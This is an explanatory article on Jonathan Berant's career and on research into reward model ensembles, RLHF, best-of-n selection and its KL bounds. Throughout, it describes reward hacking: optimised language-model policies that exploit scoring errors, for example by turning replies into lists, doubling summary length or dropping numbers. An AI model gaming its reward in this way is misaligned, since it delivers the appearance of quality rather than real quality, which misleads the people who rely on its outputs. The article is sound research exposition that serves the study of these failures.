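# Jonathan Berant on reward model ensembles and the limits of fixing reward hacking

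## Jonathan Berant's work and how reward models are exploited

Jonathan Berant is an associate professor of computer science at Tel Aviv University who works on natural language processing, the branch of AI concerned with human language. His best-known result in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend, concerns reward models, which developers train on human judgements to score responses. He was last author and one of four core contributors on *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023), which found that combining several reward models makes it harder for a language model to earn high scores with bad responses. Combining them does not eliminate the problem, because the models often make the same mistakes.

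### Career and public statements

Berant came to the field through a linguistics course at the Open University during his military service. "My head exploded," he told Hutchinson (2022) in *Giant Shift Forward*, an Azrieli Foundation profile. In 2007 he began a doctorate at Tel Aviv University under Ido Dagan. His thesis was on textual entailment, the problem of deciding whether one statement follows from another. For example, if Amazon acquires a film studio, it owns the studio, but someone who acquires a second language does not own the language. Berant used regularities such as transitivity (if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C) to help computers make such inferences.

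Berant then held postdoctoral posts at Stanford from 2012 to 2015 and at Google Research from 2015 to 2016, according to the seminar biography in Berant (2018). At Stanford he worked with Christopher Manning and Percy Liang on semantic parsing, which turns a sentence into a logical form that a computer can execute. He later joined the Tel Aviv faculty and also held a research post at the Allen Institute for AI. In his 2020 talk *Symbolic and distributed representations for question answering*, he presented a benchmark of 83,000 questions, each broken down into reasoning steps.

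Some of this earlier work touched on the problems with substitutes for human judgement. Researchers often train a semantic parser only on whether its final answer is right, so a program that reaches the right answer by a wrong route gets the same credit as a correct one. In the 2018 seminar, Berant discussed ways to combat these "spurious" programs, along with a new reinforcement learning algorithm. A year later, as Hutchinson reports, Berant and his colleagues published an article on how individual annotators' quirks get into language systems, which is relevant here because reward models also depend on annotators.

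In August 2026, Berant's university page still listed him as on leave at Google, based in Seattle, and taking no students until summer 2026. His reward papers of 2023 and 2024 list his affiliation as Google DeepMind. The most recent evidence is from *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (Berant, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a December 2025 paper revised in 2026, which lists his affiliation as Google Research and gives a Google address for correspondence. It is unclear whether he has since returned to teaching in Tel Aviv.

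Berant's views on alignment are known almost entirely from joint papers. The dblp page *Jonathan Berant* lists six papers on rewards and alignment between December 2023 and December 2024, and two more in 2025 on training through interaction between models, each with at least six co-authors. He also gave a 2024 talk, "Towards Robust Language Model Post-training", and has written some brief social media posts. The fullest statement in his own voice is the 2022 profile, which predates ChatGPT. There he told Hutchinson that only a few large companies could still build the best models, and that academics had a part to play in "making sure that these models are deployed in a safe way". He also said that trying to pass the Turing Test "doesn't lead to intelligence, but leads to deceit", and that one of the problems he planned to work on next was the wider difficulty of telling real ability from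 test-taking. He has made no known public statement on catastrophic risk from AI, on regulation or on forecasts of AI progress.

### How preferences become a score

A reward model starts out as an ordinary pretrained language model. Developers then train it further on preference data: pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the one a person preferred. The usual link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

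p(y₂ preferred to y₁ | x) = σ(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁))

The prompt is x, the two responses are y₁ and y₂, r is the score, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a three-point lead gives 95%. Training makes the choices people made as probable as possible by adjusting the reward model to maximise the average logarithm of p over all the labelled pairs.

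The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so scores of 3 and 1 fit a human choice exactly as well as scores of 103 and 101, and the data don't determine the overall level of scores for each prompt. This does no harm with a single reward model, because all comparisons are made within one prompt. It becomes a problem when several models score the same response and their scores are combined by taking the median or minimum. Eisenstein and colleagues dealt with this by adding a small term to the training objective that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. Reward models trained on labels for single responses, such as whether a summary is consistent with its source, don't need this correction.

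The fit is far from perfect. The largest reward model in *Helping or Herding?*, which the team used only to evaluate the others, gave the higher score to the response people had preferred in 79.5% of held-out pairs of summaries and 71.5% of held-out pairs of assistant replies. Part of the shortfall presumably comes from disagreement among labellers, but the rest is model error, which the next stage of training can exploit.

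### Optimising against the score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, called the policy, to earn high scores from the reward model. The policy has usually gone through a round of training on good example responses first; call that starting version π₀. RLHF then looks for the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The second is a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, measured by KL divergence. To compute the KL divergence, take the ratio of each response's probability under the new policy to its probability under the starting policy, and average the logarithm of that ratio over responses drawn from the new policy. The number λ sets how heavily the movement is penalized. The lower λ is, the further the policy moves and the more reward it gets.

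Best-of-n requires no training of the policy. The starting policy generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. This takes more computation, since every answer requires n attempts. Eisenstein and colleagues used n up to 32 for assistant replies and up to 64 for summaries of Reddit posts.

Both methods select for high scores, and a response can score high because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. If 64 candidate responses are equally good and the reward model's errors on them are normally distributed, best-of-64 returns the response with the largest error, on average about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. The user gains nothing from the selection. In a real batch, quality also varies, so the winner tends to be both better than average and overrated. How much of its high score comes from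 error depends on how large the errors are compared with the real differences in quality.

RLHF applies the same pressure gradually. The policy produces a response, the reward model scores it, and the update makes high-scoring responses more likely, regardless of why they scored well. Over thousands of updates, the policy can start producing kinds of responses that it would almost never have produced at first, whereas best-of-n can only pick from n responses sampled from the starting policy. The reward model was trained on a fixed set of responses, and as the policy changes, its responses resemble that set less and less. Researchers call this mismatch distribution shift, and it makes the reward model more likely to score responses incorrectly.

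Eisenstein and colleagues describe the result as a "semi-adversarial dynamic". It produces reward hacking, in which the policy earns a high score by exploiting errors in the reward rather than by giving better responses. In one example from their experiments, a single reward model gave an off-topic reply a positive score. Researchers also call this "reward gaming" or "overoptimisation", though "overoptimisation" has a narrower and more useful sense, the stage at which the score used in training still rises while quality by some other measure falls. Reward hacking requires no intent to cheat, because an optimiser that raises a flawed score will do so partly by exploiting the flaws.

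### What the KL penalty can and cannot do

The penalty in the RLHF objective does protect against the worst of this, because it keeps outlandish exploits rare unless the reward model overrates them enormously. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) note in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the objective has a closed-form solution. The ideal policy takes each response's original probability, multiplies it by e^(r/λ), and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. A nonsense string that the starting policy would produce once in a billion tries therefore needs a score advantage of about 21 times λ before it becomes common.

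The score is true quality plus error, so the multiplier is e^(quality/λ) times e^(error/λ). If two responses are equally good and equally likely at the start, but the reward model overrates one by one point, the optimised policy at λ = 0.5 gives the overrated response about 7.4 times as often as the other. Raising λ to 2 reduces this to about 1.6 times, which is a clear improvement. But a response that really is one point better gets the same multipliers, so raising λ weakens the policy's preference for better responses as much as its preference for overrated ones. The reward model still wrongly ranks the overrated response above the equally good one.

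Eisenstein and colleagues add a second limitation, that the penalty keeps the policy near its own starting point, which is generally not where the preference data came from. In their assistant experiments, a model with 52 billion parameters had written the responses that people compared, while the policy in training was a small version of Google's PaLM 2. Keeping the policy close to the small model's original behavior does not ensure that it stays close to the responses the reward model learned from. They also point out that developers want the policy to move when the reward is trustworthy, since that is the purpose of training. The penalty discourages justified and unjustified moves alike, so they treat it as a complement to better reward models.

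### How far best-of-n moves the policy

Best-of-n has no λ, but it too shifts the distribution of responses, and researchers want to know how far so that they can compare it with RLHF at equal distance. For years papers used a simple formula for its KL divergence from the starting policy:

log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula comes from ranking every response the policy could give to a prompt from lowest reward to highest. For each response, u is the share of probability at or below it. For a single draw, u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The best of n draws falls below u with probability uⁿ, so its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹, which is also the factor by which best-of-n multiplies the probability of a response at u. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over best-of-n draws, or log n + (n − 1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/n, so the KL divergence is log n −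 (n − 1)/n.

For n = 64, subtracting 63/64 (0.98) from the natural logarithm of 64 (4.16) gives about 3.17 nats, the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural. This means best-of-64 makes the responses it returns about 24 times as probable, on a geometric average, as they were before selection.

Beirami, Berant and five colleagues proved that this figure is an upper bound, though the literature had assumed it was the exact value. The derivation treats u as continuous, which in effect means that the same response never appears twice among the n draws. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0. Best-of-n returns the worse output only if all n draws produce it, which happens with probability 1/2ⁿ. As n grows, the policy converges on the better output, and its KL divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats. The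 formula, however, gives 3.17 nats at n = 64 and grows without limit.

How much this matters depends on the task. If no single response has a probability above δ, the formula overshoots by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. At n = 64, with no response likelier than one in a million, the error is at most 0.008 nats, so the old formula is probably fine for tasks with long and varied responses. It is less accurate when a few responses have most of the probability. In tests with Google's Gemma 9B model on prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", Beirami and colleagues found it loose at n of only about 20. They proposed a replacement estimate based on how probable the selected response was under the starting policy. They conjecture that this estimate is also an upper bound on average, which tens of thousands of random numerical trials support, but they have no proof. Earlier comparisons had overestimated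 how far best-of-n moved from the starting policy, so its real trade-off between reward and distance was at least as good as the published curves showed.

For reward hacking, it matters that the formula depends on n and not on the quality of the reward model. At n = 64, a scorer that gave every response a fixed random number would move the policy just as far as an excellent one. KL divergence measures how much selection has taken place, but other evidence is needed to tell whether the selection was for quality or for error.

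The same goes for a second bound in the paper, on the win rate, which is how often a best-of-n response beats a single response from the starting policy. Of n + 1 draws, n go to best-of-n and one goes to its opponent. The top response is equally likely to be any of the draws, so best-of-n wins at most n/(n + 1) of the time, or 98.5% for n = 64. A win here means a higher score from the same reward model used to select the best-of-n response, so a policy could come close to the bound and still give responses that people like no better than before.

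## Why reward models disagree under optimisation, and what combining them gains

We can check whether best-of-n selected for quality or for the reward model's errors by scoring its choices with a second reward model. Suppose two reward models are trained on the same preference data and do equally well on held-out comparisons. If one scores a summary highest out of 64 and the other gives it a much lower score, at least one of the scores is wrong. Averaging the scores should make it harder for a bad response to win, as long as the two models don't have the same errors.

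### A negative result from 2022

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) instead used groups of reward models to try to reduce the number of human labels needed, by collecting labels only for the comparisons on which the models disagreed most. Every model in a group started from the same pretrained language model, but had its own randomly initialised final layer and was trained on its own random half of the preference data. With 4,096 labelled comparisons of Reddit summaries, choosing comparisons by disagreement produced a reward model no better than one trained on randomly chosen comparisons.

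To find out why, Gleave and Irving trained one reward model on all the data and treated its predictions as the truth. They found that the models in a group disagreed more where the group was more wrong, but only slightly. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was about 0.25 for groups of three and at most 0.36 for groups of 42, so disagreement accounted for at most 13% of the variation in error. Gleave and Irving suspected that the models were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. They suggested pretraining several but did not test this.

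### Twenty-five reward models for each task

Eisenstein and colleagues did test it against reward hacking. They pretrained T5, a Google language model, from scratch five times at each of three sizes: base (220 million parameters), large (770 million) and XL (3 billion). The five runs differed only in their random seed, a number that determined the starting weights and which sample of web text the model saw. They then finetuned each pretrained model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. They released all 15 pretrained models.

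The experiments covered three tasks. In the first, a policy summarised Reddit posts, and the reward models learned from human comparisons of summaries. In the second, the policy wrote the next reply in a conversation with an assistant. The team used half of the 44,000 human comparisons for this task to train the reward models and half for the policy. In the third, the policy wrote news summaries that were meant to be consistent with the article. The reward models for this task learned from examples labelled for whether one text follows from another, a problem Berant had worked on in his thesis.

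The team used models rather than people to judge the outputs. Their main evaluator was a single reward model built on T5-XXL, the largest T5, and finetuned on the same data as the smaller reward models. They report the average score it gave and, using it as the judge, the optimised policy's win rate against the starting policy. Because T5-XXL might share the smaller models' errors, they also used PaLM 2-Large, which was not trained on the reward data. They prompted it to choose the better of two responses, eight times in each order, and took a majority vote. All these models date from 2023 or earlier and are far smaller than the leading models of 2026, so the comparisons between methods are more likely to carry over to newer models than the exact figures are.

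### Equal accuracy, different scores

The 25 reward models look interchangeable on familiar data. The XL models match human preferences on 71.4% of held-out summary comparisons, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. The figures for assistant replies are 69.2% and 0.6 points.

Reward models disagree more once one of them is used to select outputs. An XL reward model gives a randomly drawn summary an average score of 0.67, but gives the summary it ranks highest out of 64 a score of 2.88, an apparent improvement of 2.21. Models with the same pretraining seed score the selected summary 2.63, and models with a different pretraining seed score it 2.35. Based on the scores from models with a different pretraining seed, about a quarter of the apparent improvement was error.

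Some gap is expected because best-of-n favours overrated responses. The seed comparison shows where the errors come from. The XL model that picks a response scores it 0.53 points higher than models from other pretraining runs do, and more than half of this excess also appears in the scores of models from the same pretraining run. In base models the gap is smaller, at 0.28 points, but nearly three-quarters of it comes from pretraining. Averaging over finetuning seeds can't remove the part that comes from pretraining.

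Reward models also often differ in which summary they rank highest. In best-of-16 selection, two XL reward models from different pretraining runs rank the same summary highest 40% of the time, compared with 57% for two that share a pretraining run. Random choice from 16 candidates would produce agreement about 6% of the time. Some of the disagreement is probably harmless, since several candidates can be nearly equal in quality, but the score gaps suggest that not all of it is.

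Researchers call this underspecification, meaning that many models fit the training data equally well but behave differently on new data. Preference data constrain a reward model mainly on responses like those in the data. On less familiar responses, the score depends more on what the model learned in pretraining and on how finetuning happened to adjust it. Best-of-n makes the problem worse because it promotes the outputs on which reward models are more likely to disagree, as Eisenstein, Berant and colleagues reported in *Reward Model Underspecification in Language Model Alignment*, the 2023 workshop forerunner of the study.

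RLHF also makes reward models disagree more. Every 2,000 training steps, the team sampled five summaries per prompt from the policy and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The rankings became less alike during training, particularly at low λ, where the KL penalty is weak. Models with different pretraining seeds agreed substantially less than models that shared one.

### Putting the scores on one scale

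The Bradley-Terry formula doesn't fix the level of the scores for each prompt, so every model in an ensemble can add its own constant to them. These constants don't affect how the mean ranks responses to a prompt, because they shift every response's mean by the same amount, but they can affect how the minimum ranks them. If one model happens to score every response to a prompt ten points below the others, its score is always the minimum, and the ensemble is reduced to that one model. The median has a similar problem, since the model with the middle constant can end up determining the ranking.

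The correction that Eisenstein and colleagues added gives the following loss for each labelled pair, where y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ the rejected one:

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) + η · (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))²

They set η to 0.01. With this setting, scores of 103 and 101 incur a penalty of about 416, scores of 3 and 1 incur a penalty of 0.16, and scores of 1 and −1 incur no penalty.

Other projects have adopted this small part of the study. Hugging Face's widely used training library, TRL, offers the term as an option that is off by default, and the *TRL documentation* gives 0.01 as an example value. *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, also includes the term in its ensemble loss.

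### Four rules for combining scores

Eisenstein and colleagues combined five reward models at a time. The models in a finetune ensemble share one pretrained model and differ only in finetuning seed, while those in a pretrain ensemble each have a different pretraining seed. The team combined the models' scores by taking the mean, the median, the minimum, or the mean minus the standard deviation, which lowers a response's score when the models disagree about it.

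An invented example shows how the rules differ. Five models score a good reply and an off-topic one, and the first model scores the off-topic reply too high.

| | Scores | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good reply | 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1, 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.86 |
| Off-topic reply | 3.0, 0.1, 0.0, −0.2, −0.4 | 0.5 | 0.0 | −0.4 | −0.76 |

The first model alone ranks the off-topic reply first, but the ensemble ranks the good one first under every rule. If the first model's error were larger and it gave the off-topic reply 6.0, that reply's mean would rise to 1.1, and it would win under the mean but not under the other three rules. The minimum is instead vulnerable to a score that is too low. If one model wrongly gave the good reply −1.0, that would become the good reply's minimum, and the off-topic reply would win with −0.4.

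The choice of combining rule mattered little. With XL pretrain ensembles and best-of-64 summaries, the mean had a win rate of 90.0%, the mean minus the standard deviation 89.5%, the median 88.9% and the minimum 88.3%. The cautious rules were slightly ahead only with base models on summaries, which the team takes as a sign that high variance is a bigger problem in that setting.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, found much the same with five newer automatic judges. They compared six rules for combining the judges' scores, using each rule to pick the best of 32 answers to each of 120 school-level maths problems. The mean chose a correct answer 10.0% of the time and the minimum 10.8%, a difference well within the noise, and no other rule clearly beat the mean. The test is weak because the model writing the answers was right only about 3% of the time. Still,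 neither study gives much reason to use anything more complex than the mean.

### Gains in best-of-n

The table gives win rates under the mean rule, with T5-XXL as the evaluator. The summaries use best-of-64 and the assistant replies best-of-32.

| Task | Size of reward models | Single model | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Base | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
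| Summaries | Large | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Summaries | XL | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Assistant replies | Base | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Assistant replies | Large | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Assistant replies | XL | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

Pretrain ensembles come first in every row. The highest possible win rate for best-of-64 is 98.5%, which would be reached if T5-XXL itself were used to choose the output. On summaries, a single XL model falls 13.2 points short of that. A finetune ensemble closes 2.0 points of the gap, and a pretrain ensemble closes 4.7, or about a third, which is a useful gain but leaves most of the gap open.

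Ensembling separately pretrained reward models takes a lot of compute. Five large models do about as well on summaries as a single XL model (85.0% against 85.3%), but they have 3.9 billion parameters in total to the XL model's 3 billion, and all five have to be pretrained. A developer with enough compute for only one of these options might do as well to train a bigger reward model. An ensemble of XL models beats both, however, so the gains from size and ensembling add up.

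Because prompting PaLM 2 was costly, the team used it only for the XL reward models. It also rated the ensembles' choices above those of single models on both tasks. The pretrain ensemble's lead over the finetune ensemble was statistically significant for summaries but not for assistant replies, so the case for separate pretraining is weaker there.

### Overoptimisation under RLHF

In best-of-n, raising n from 32 to 64 still helped. Reward models from other pretrainings gave the chosen responses higher scores at n = 64, even though the model used for selection overrated them. RLHF moves the policy much further from its start than best-of-n does, and under RLHF the evaluator's scores begin to fall. The next table shows T5-XXL's average score for summaries after RLHF, again under the mean rule. A lower λ lets the policy move further to increase reward.

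| Reward models | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.03 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, single | −0.40 | −0.46 | −1.78 |
| Base, finetune ensemble | −0.39 | −0.46 | −1.31 |
| Base, pretrain ensemble | −0.37 | −0.34 | −0.82 |
| Large, single | 0.76 | 1.51 | 1.43 |
| Large, finetune ensemble | 0.78 | 1.66 | 1.56 |
| Large, pretrain ensemble | 0.86 | 1.85 | 2.04 |
| XL, single | 0.79 | 1.59 | 1.73 |
| XL, finetune ensemble | 1.07 | 2.09 | 2.36 |
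| XL, pretrain ensemble | 0.96 | 2.00 | 2.37 |

The benefit of separate pretraining is clearest in the large models. When λ falls from 0.03 to 0.01, the evaluator's score rises from 1.85 to 2.04 for a pretrain ensemble, but drops for a single model and for a finetune ensemble, which is overoptimisation. The finetune result depends somewhat on how the ensemble combines its rewards. If it uses the mean minus the standard deviation, the score rises slightly, from 1.53 to 1.58.

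With base models, the score falls with every method. The pretrain ensemble's score falls least, but it still drops considerably, from −0.34 to −0.82. At λ = 0.01, the policy trained with a single base model scores well below one trained at λ = 0.5, which barely changes from its starting point and scores −0.97. The pattern is similar for assistant replies. When λ falls from 0.05 to 0.025, the score drops from 1.03 to −0.35 with a single base model, and from 1.75 to 1.22 with a pretrain ensemble of base models.

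When the team plotted score against KL divergence, pretrain ensembles consistently beat finetune ensembles on summaries and assistant replies. The two look almost equal in the table at XL size, but its rows aren't strictly comparable because two policies trained with the same λ can end up at different distances from where they started. On the factual news summaries, both kinds of ensemble gained only a little, and the pretraining seed made little difference.

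The XL rows probably also look better than they should. Evaluation with PaLM 2 showed more reward hacking than evaluation with T5-XXL, with win rates that fell as the policy moved further from its starting point. This is likely because T5-XXL was trained on the same preference data as the models it was used to evaluate. If those data make a feature look better than it is, T5-XXL can overrate it along with the smaller models, and a policy that exploits it appears to improve. PaLM 2 was not trained on those comparisons. The team cites earlier work in which judgements from this kind of prompt correlated well with human ones, but without human ratings of these outputs it is hard to tell how much hacking PaLM 2 missed.

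### How correlation limits the gain

A standard statistical formula, which Afrin and Shihab apply to this problem, helps explain why separate pretraining pays. Suppose J reward models have errors of equal variance σ², with an average correlation of ρ between pairs. The variance of their average error is

σ² · (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

If the errors of five models are independent, averaging the models cuts the error variance to a fifth of a single model's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 60%, and adding more models can't bring it below 50%. In the earlier case of 64 equally good responses with normally distributed errors, a single model overrates its choice by about 2.3 standard deviations. Five models with a correlation of 0.5 overrate theirs by about 1.8, and five independent models by about 1.0. Finetune ensembles presumably have the higher correlation, though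 Eisenstein and colleagues report agreement between models, not the correlation. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four judges reduced the variance only as much as about one and a half independent judges would have.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues at Apple (2026) proved a more optimistic theorem in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. As a developer averages more reward models, the resulting policy approaches the one that a perfect reward model would produce. The shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of models, so four times as many models halve it. But the proof assumes that the models' errors cancel out on average, which is unlikely for reward models trained on the same comparisons. The team leaves systematic bias to future work.

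Developers could look to different model families for more diversity than a new seed provides. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preference data. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the one built on Google's Gemma rated variants of "Love" highest, and the one built on Meta's Llama rated variants of "Freedom" highest. The team then trained its own pairs of reward models with identical data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two families narrowed early in training and then stopped closing. Mitigating the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. *RewardUQ* found that a reward model's size and the model it starts from affect performance more than the other design choices it tested.

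Mixing families should therefore lower the correlation, but one experiment suggests that this may not be enough to prevent reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy on school maths problems, using a reward averaged over evaluators from four families (Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral). The evaluators were general language models, not reward models trained on preferences, and one of them was the policy itself, which may have made the reward easier to exploit. The averaged reward was smoother than a single evaluator's, and accuracy improved at first. With longer training, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell.

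## Errors that every model in the ensemble shares

Averaging cannot remove errors that the reward models share. To look for such errors, Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies on the mean score of a pretrain ensemble of large reward models and on each member's score alone, and tracked simple statistics of the policies' outputs during training. They found five changes in the outputs that averaging did not prevent.

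### Lists, long summaries and missing numbers

In the assistant task, about 8% of the replies in the preference data were lists, with about the same share among preferred and rejected replies. After RLHF with the ensemble, roughly half of the policy's replies were lists. RLHF with each of three of the five members alone also produced about 50% lists, so the members probably didn't all favour lists equally, but enough of them did to raise the ensemble's mean reward for lists.

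Reddit summaries doubled in length. The longest sequence of characters that a summary shared with its post, allowing for gaps, also doubled, which the team interprets as more copying. Part of that increase is probably mechanical, because a longer summary has more characters to match. The summaries people preferred in the preference data were slightly longer and copied slightly more than the ones they rejected, but were still much shorter than those the policy eventually wrote.

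News summaries, by contrast, became shorter, and fewer of them contained numbers. The reward models for this task scored summaries on whether the article supported them, and a summary that makes fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong. The team suspects that ensembles gained so little on this task because short summaries can easily get a high score from every member.

A news summary without its numbers has clearly lost content, but some readers may welcome a list or a longer summary of a Reddit post. The statistics do show that the policies moved far outside the preference data, toward outputs that the ensemble scored higher without any human judgement to support those scores.

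### How a slight preference becomes a large change

A small bonus in the reward can produce a change this large. Suppose a policy starts out writing lists 8% of the time, and the reward model scores a list 0.12 points above an equally good reply in prose. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap corresponds to a 53% chance that the list is preferred. At λ = 0.05, a setting used in the assistant experiments, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of a list by e^(0.12/0.05), or about 11, so lists make up about 49% of its replies.

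If all five reward models in an ensemble give lists the same bonus, the mean, median and minimum of their scores all include it. When lists are equally common among preferred and rejected replies, the comparisons do little to constrain how a model scores the format, and the bonus can come from pretraining or from some other feature that tends to accompany lists. For length, however, the data contain a real but slight preference, which each model learns and then extends to lengths it has never seen.

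An ensemble can reveal an error only if its members disagree about it. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier work on ensembles in general, which found that disagreement is a good guide to uncertainty near the boundary between two classes but understates it far from the training data. For example, five reward models trained on summaries of 20 to 40 words might learn that each extra word is worth between 0.018 and 0.022 points. They would then score an 80-word summary 0.72 to 0.88 points higher than a 40-word one. Their estimates differ by at most 0.16 points, but if readers prefer the shorter summary, all five are wrong by more than 0.7. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean would hardly change the result.

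The team expects the same weakness in other methods that do not account for distance from the preference data, such as Monte Carlo dropout, which gets several scores from one model by randomly switching off parts of it. They recommend methods that explicitly represent how far a response is from that data.

### What the judges' scores cannot reveal

Afrin and Shihab proved that no analysis of the scores alone can detect a shared error. They treat each judge's score as the sum of the response's true quality, an offset for the prompt and an error. Lowering the true quality of long summaries by some amount and raising every judge's error on them by the same amount leaves every score unchanged. The scores are therefore the same whether long summaries are better and the judges are right, or long summaries are no better and every judge overrates them. Telling these cases apart requires outside evidence,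 such as human ratings or checkable answers, or further assumptions about the errors.

Low disagreement can even accompany high risk. As the formula for averaged errors showed, the variance of the mean error rises with the average correlation ρ. The expected disagreement, measured as the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, falls: for J judges with error variance σ², it is σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J. The two always add up to σ². With five judges and σ² = 1, they come to:

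| Correlation of errors | Variance of the mean error | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

At a correlation of 0.9, a thousand judges would do little better than five.

Afrin and Shihab also bound how much selection can inflate scores. If the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, and v is the variance of the mean error, the best of K candidates is overrated on average by at most √(2v log K), apart from the offset for the prompt. With K = 64, the limit is about 1.3 points for v = 0.2 and 2.2 for v = 0.6. Going from 64 candidates to 4,096 raises it by only 41%. This is a theoretical upper bound, not a measured relationship. It extends to a policy that keeps changing in response to the scores only if the errors stay as well behaved as they were at the start, which RLHF doesn't guarantee.

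Afrin and Shihab tested real reward models from three families (DeBERTa, Gemma and Mistral), measuring quality with a Llama-based reward model. Two small language models each wrote 32 candidate responses for each of 200 prompts. Going from one reward model to an ensemble of four reduced the overrating of the selected response from 1.19 to 0.80 for one generator and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the other. The quality lost by not picking the best candidate fell much less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. They tested only one ensemble of each size, so some of the change may be due to which reward models were added.

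Their later test on maths problems avoided this by averaging over every possible panel. All five judges together picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single judge did, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8 points.

A program can check the answer to a maths problem. For other tasks, the judges have to be compared with a reference model, whose own mistakes look exactly like errors that all the judges share. Two reference models from different families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on maths problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended to rank responses in opposite orders. Shared error in open-ended writing is therefore hard to measure with models like these.

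### A more favourable finding

Coste, Anwar and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), two months before *Helping or Herding?*. Instead of human labellers, they used a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters to label pairs of responses and later to evaluate the optimised policy. The reward models they trained had between 7 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and each ensemble had five members that differed only in finetuning seed. In half of the experiments, they flipped 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement between people.

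With 44-million-parameter models and best-of-n up to n = 12,500, ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% over a single model, and by about 75% when the labels were noisy. Taking the minimum of the models' scores, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean, eliminated overoptimisation. The plain mean did so only with clean labels. Under RLHF, the first two methods reduced overoptimisation but needed a KL penalty of 0.01 to stop it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger, which noticeably lowered performance.

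These are strong results, and the two studies agree more than their titles suggest. Neither found overoptimisation with cautious ensembles in best-of-n, but in both, ensembles alone failed to prevent it under RLHF in at least some settings. Eisenstein and colleagues attribute their more negative conclusion partly to human labels. This is plausible because the gold model defines what counts as good, so if it overrates long answers, a policy that writes them gets a better gold score and the evaluation shows no error. Human judgements can also consistently favour particular features, whereas random label flips don't.

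The disagreement within Coste and colleagues' ensembles fits this account. When they trained a policy on the mean score with noisy labels, the variance between members grew about 2.5 times, but with the variance penalty it grew by only about 20%. The policy trained on the mean had been exploiting errors of individual members, which a cautious rule can catch. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, the choice of rule made little difference, as one would expect if the members shared more of the error.

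The length of training may matter too. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy roughly to convergence for each λ, while Coste and colleagues scored policies at points during runs that usually lasted 3,000 steps. A policy partway through a run may not yet have learned the exploits available to it. Training length can't explain the best-of-n results, because best-of-n doesn't train the policy.

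Reading the outputs probably made the biggest difference. When Eisenstein and colleagues used a pretrain ensemble of large reward models, T5-XXL's score for the summaries kept rising as they lowered λ to 0.01. The ensemble showed no overoptimisation by that kind of score, which is how Coste and colleagues judged theirs. Yet reward models of the same size led to the doubled summaries.

No one has run an experiment that changes only the source of the labels, which would settle the question. Fu and Xue (2026) come closest in *UMM-RM*, where they largely followed the procedure of Coste and colleagues, including the KL penalty of 0.01, but trained on human preferences. The gold score of a policy trained with a single reward model rose early and then collapsed. Fu and Xue's own method generally beat ensembles of four seeds, but its gold score also declined after peaking. This suggests that human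 labels make the problem harder, although the models and the evaluator also differed.

### Cheaper ensembles

Scoring a response with five reward models takes five times the computation of scoring it with one, so researchers have looked for ways to get the benefit of an ensemble from a single model. In 2024, Ramé and colleagues proposed WARM, which averages the weights of several finetuned reward models into one model. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) put three scoring layers on top of one shared model. This design reached a gold score similar to that of three full reward models and needed one pass over the training data, while each full model was trained for three passes.

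Fu and Xue copied parts of one model into eight "experts", trained them together and merged them back into one model. With four or six experts active at a time, the merged model generally got higher gold scores than WARM or the seed ensembles. But their gold model, like T5-XXL, was trained on the same preference data as the models it evaluated, so it may share their errors.

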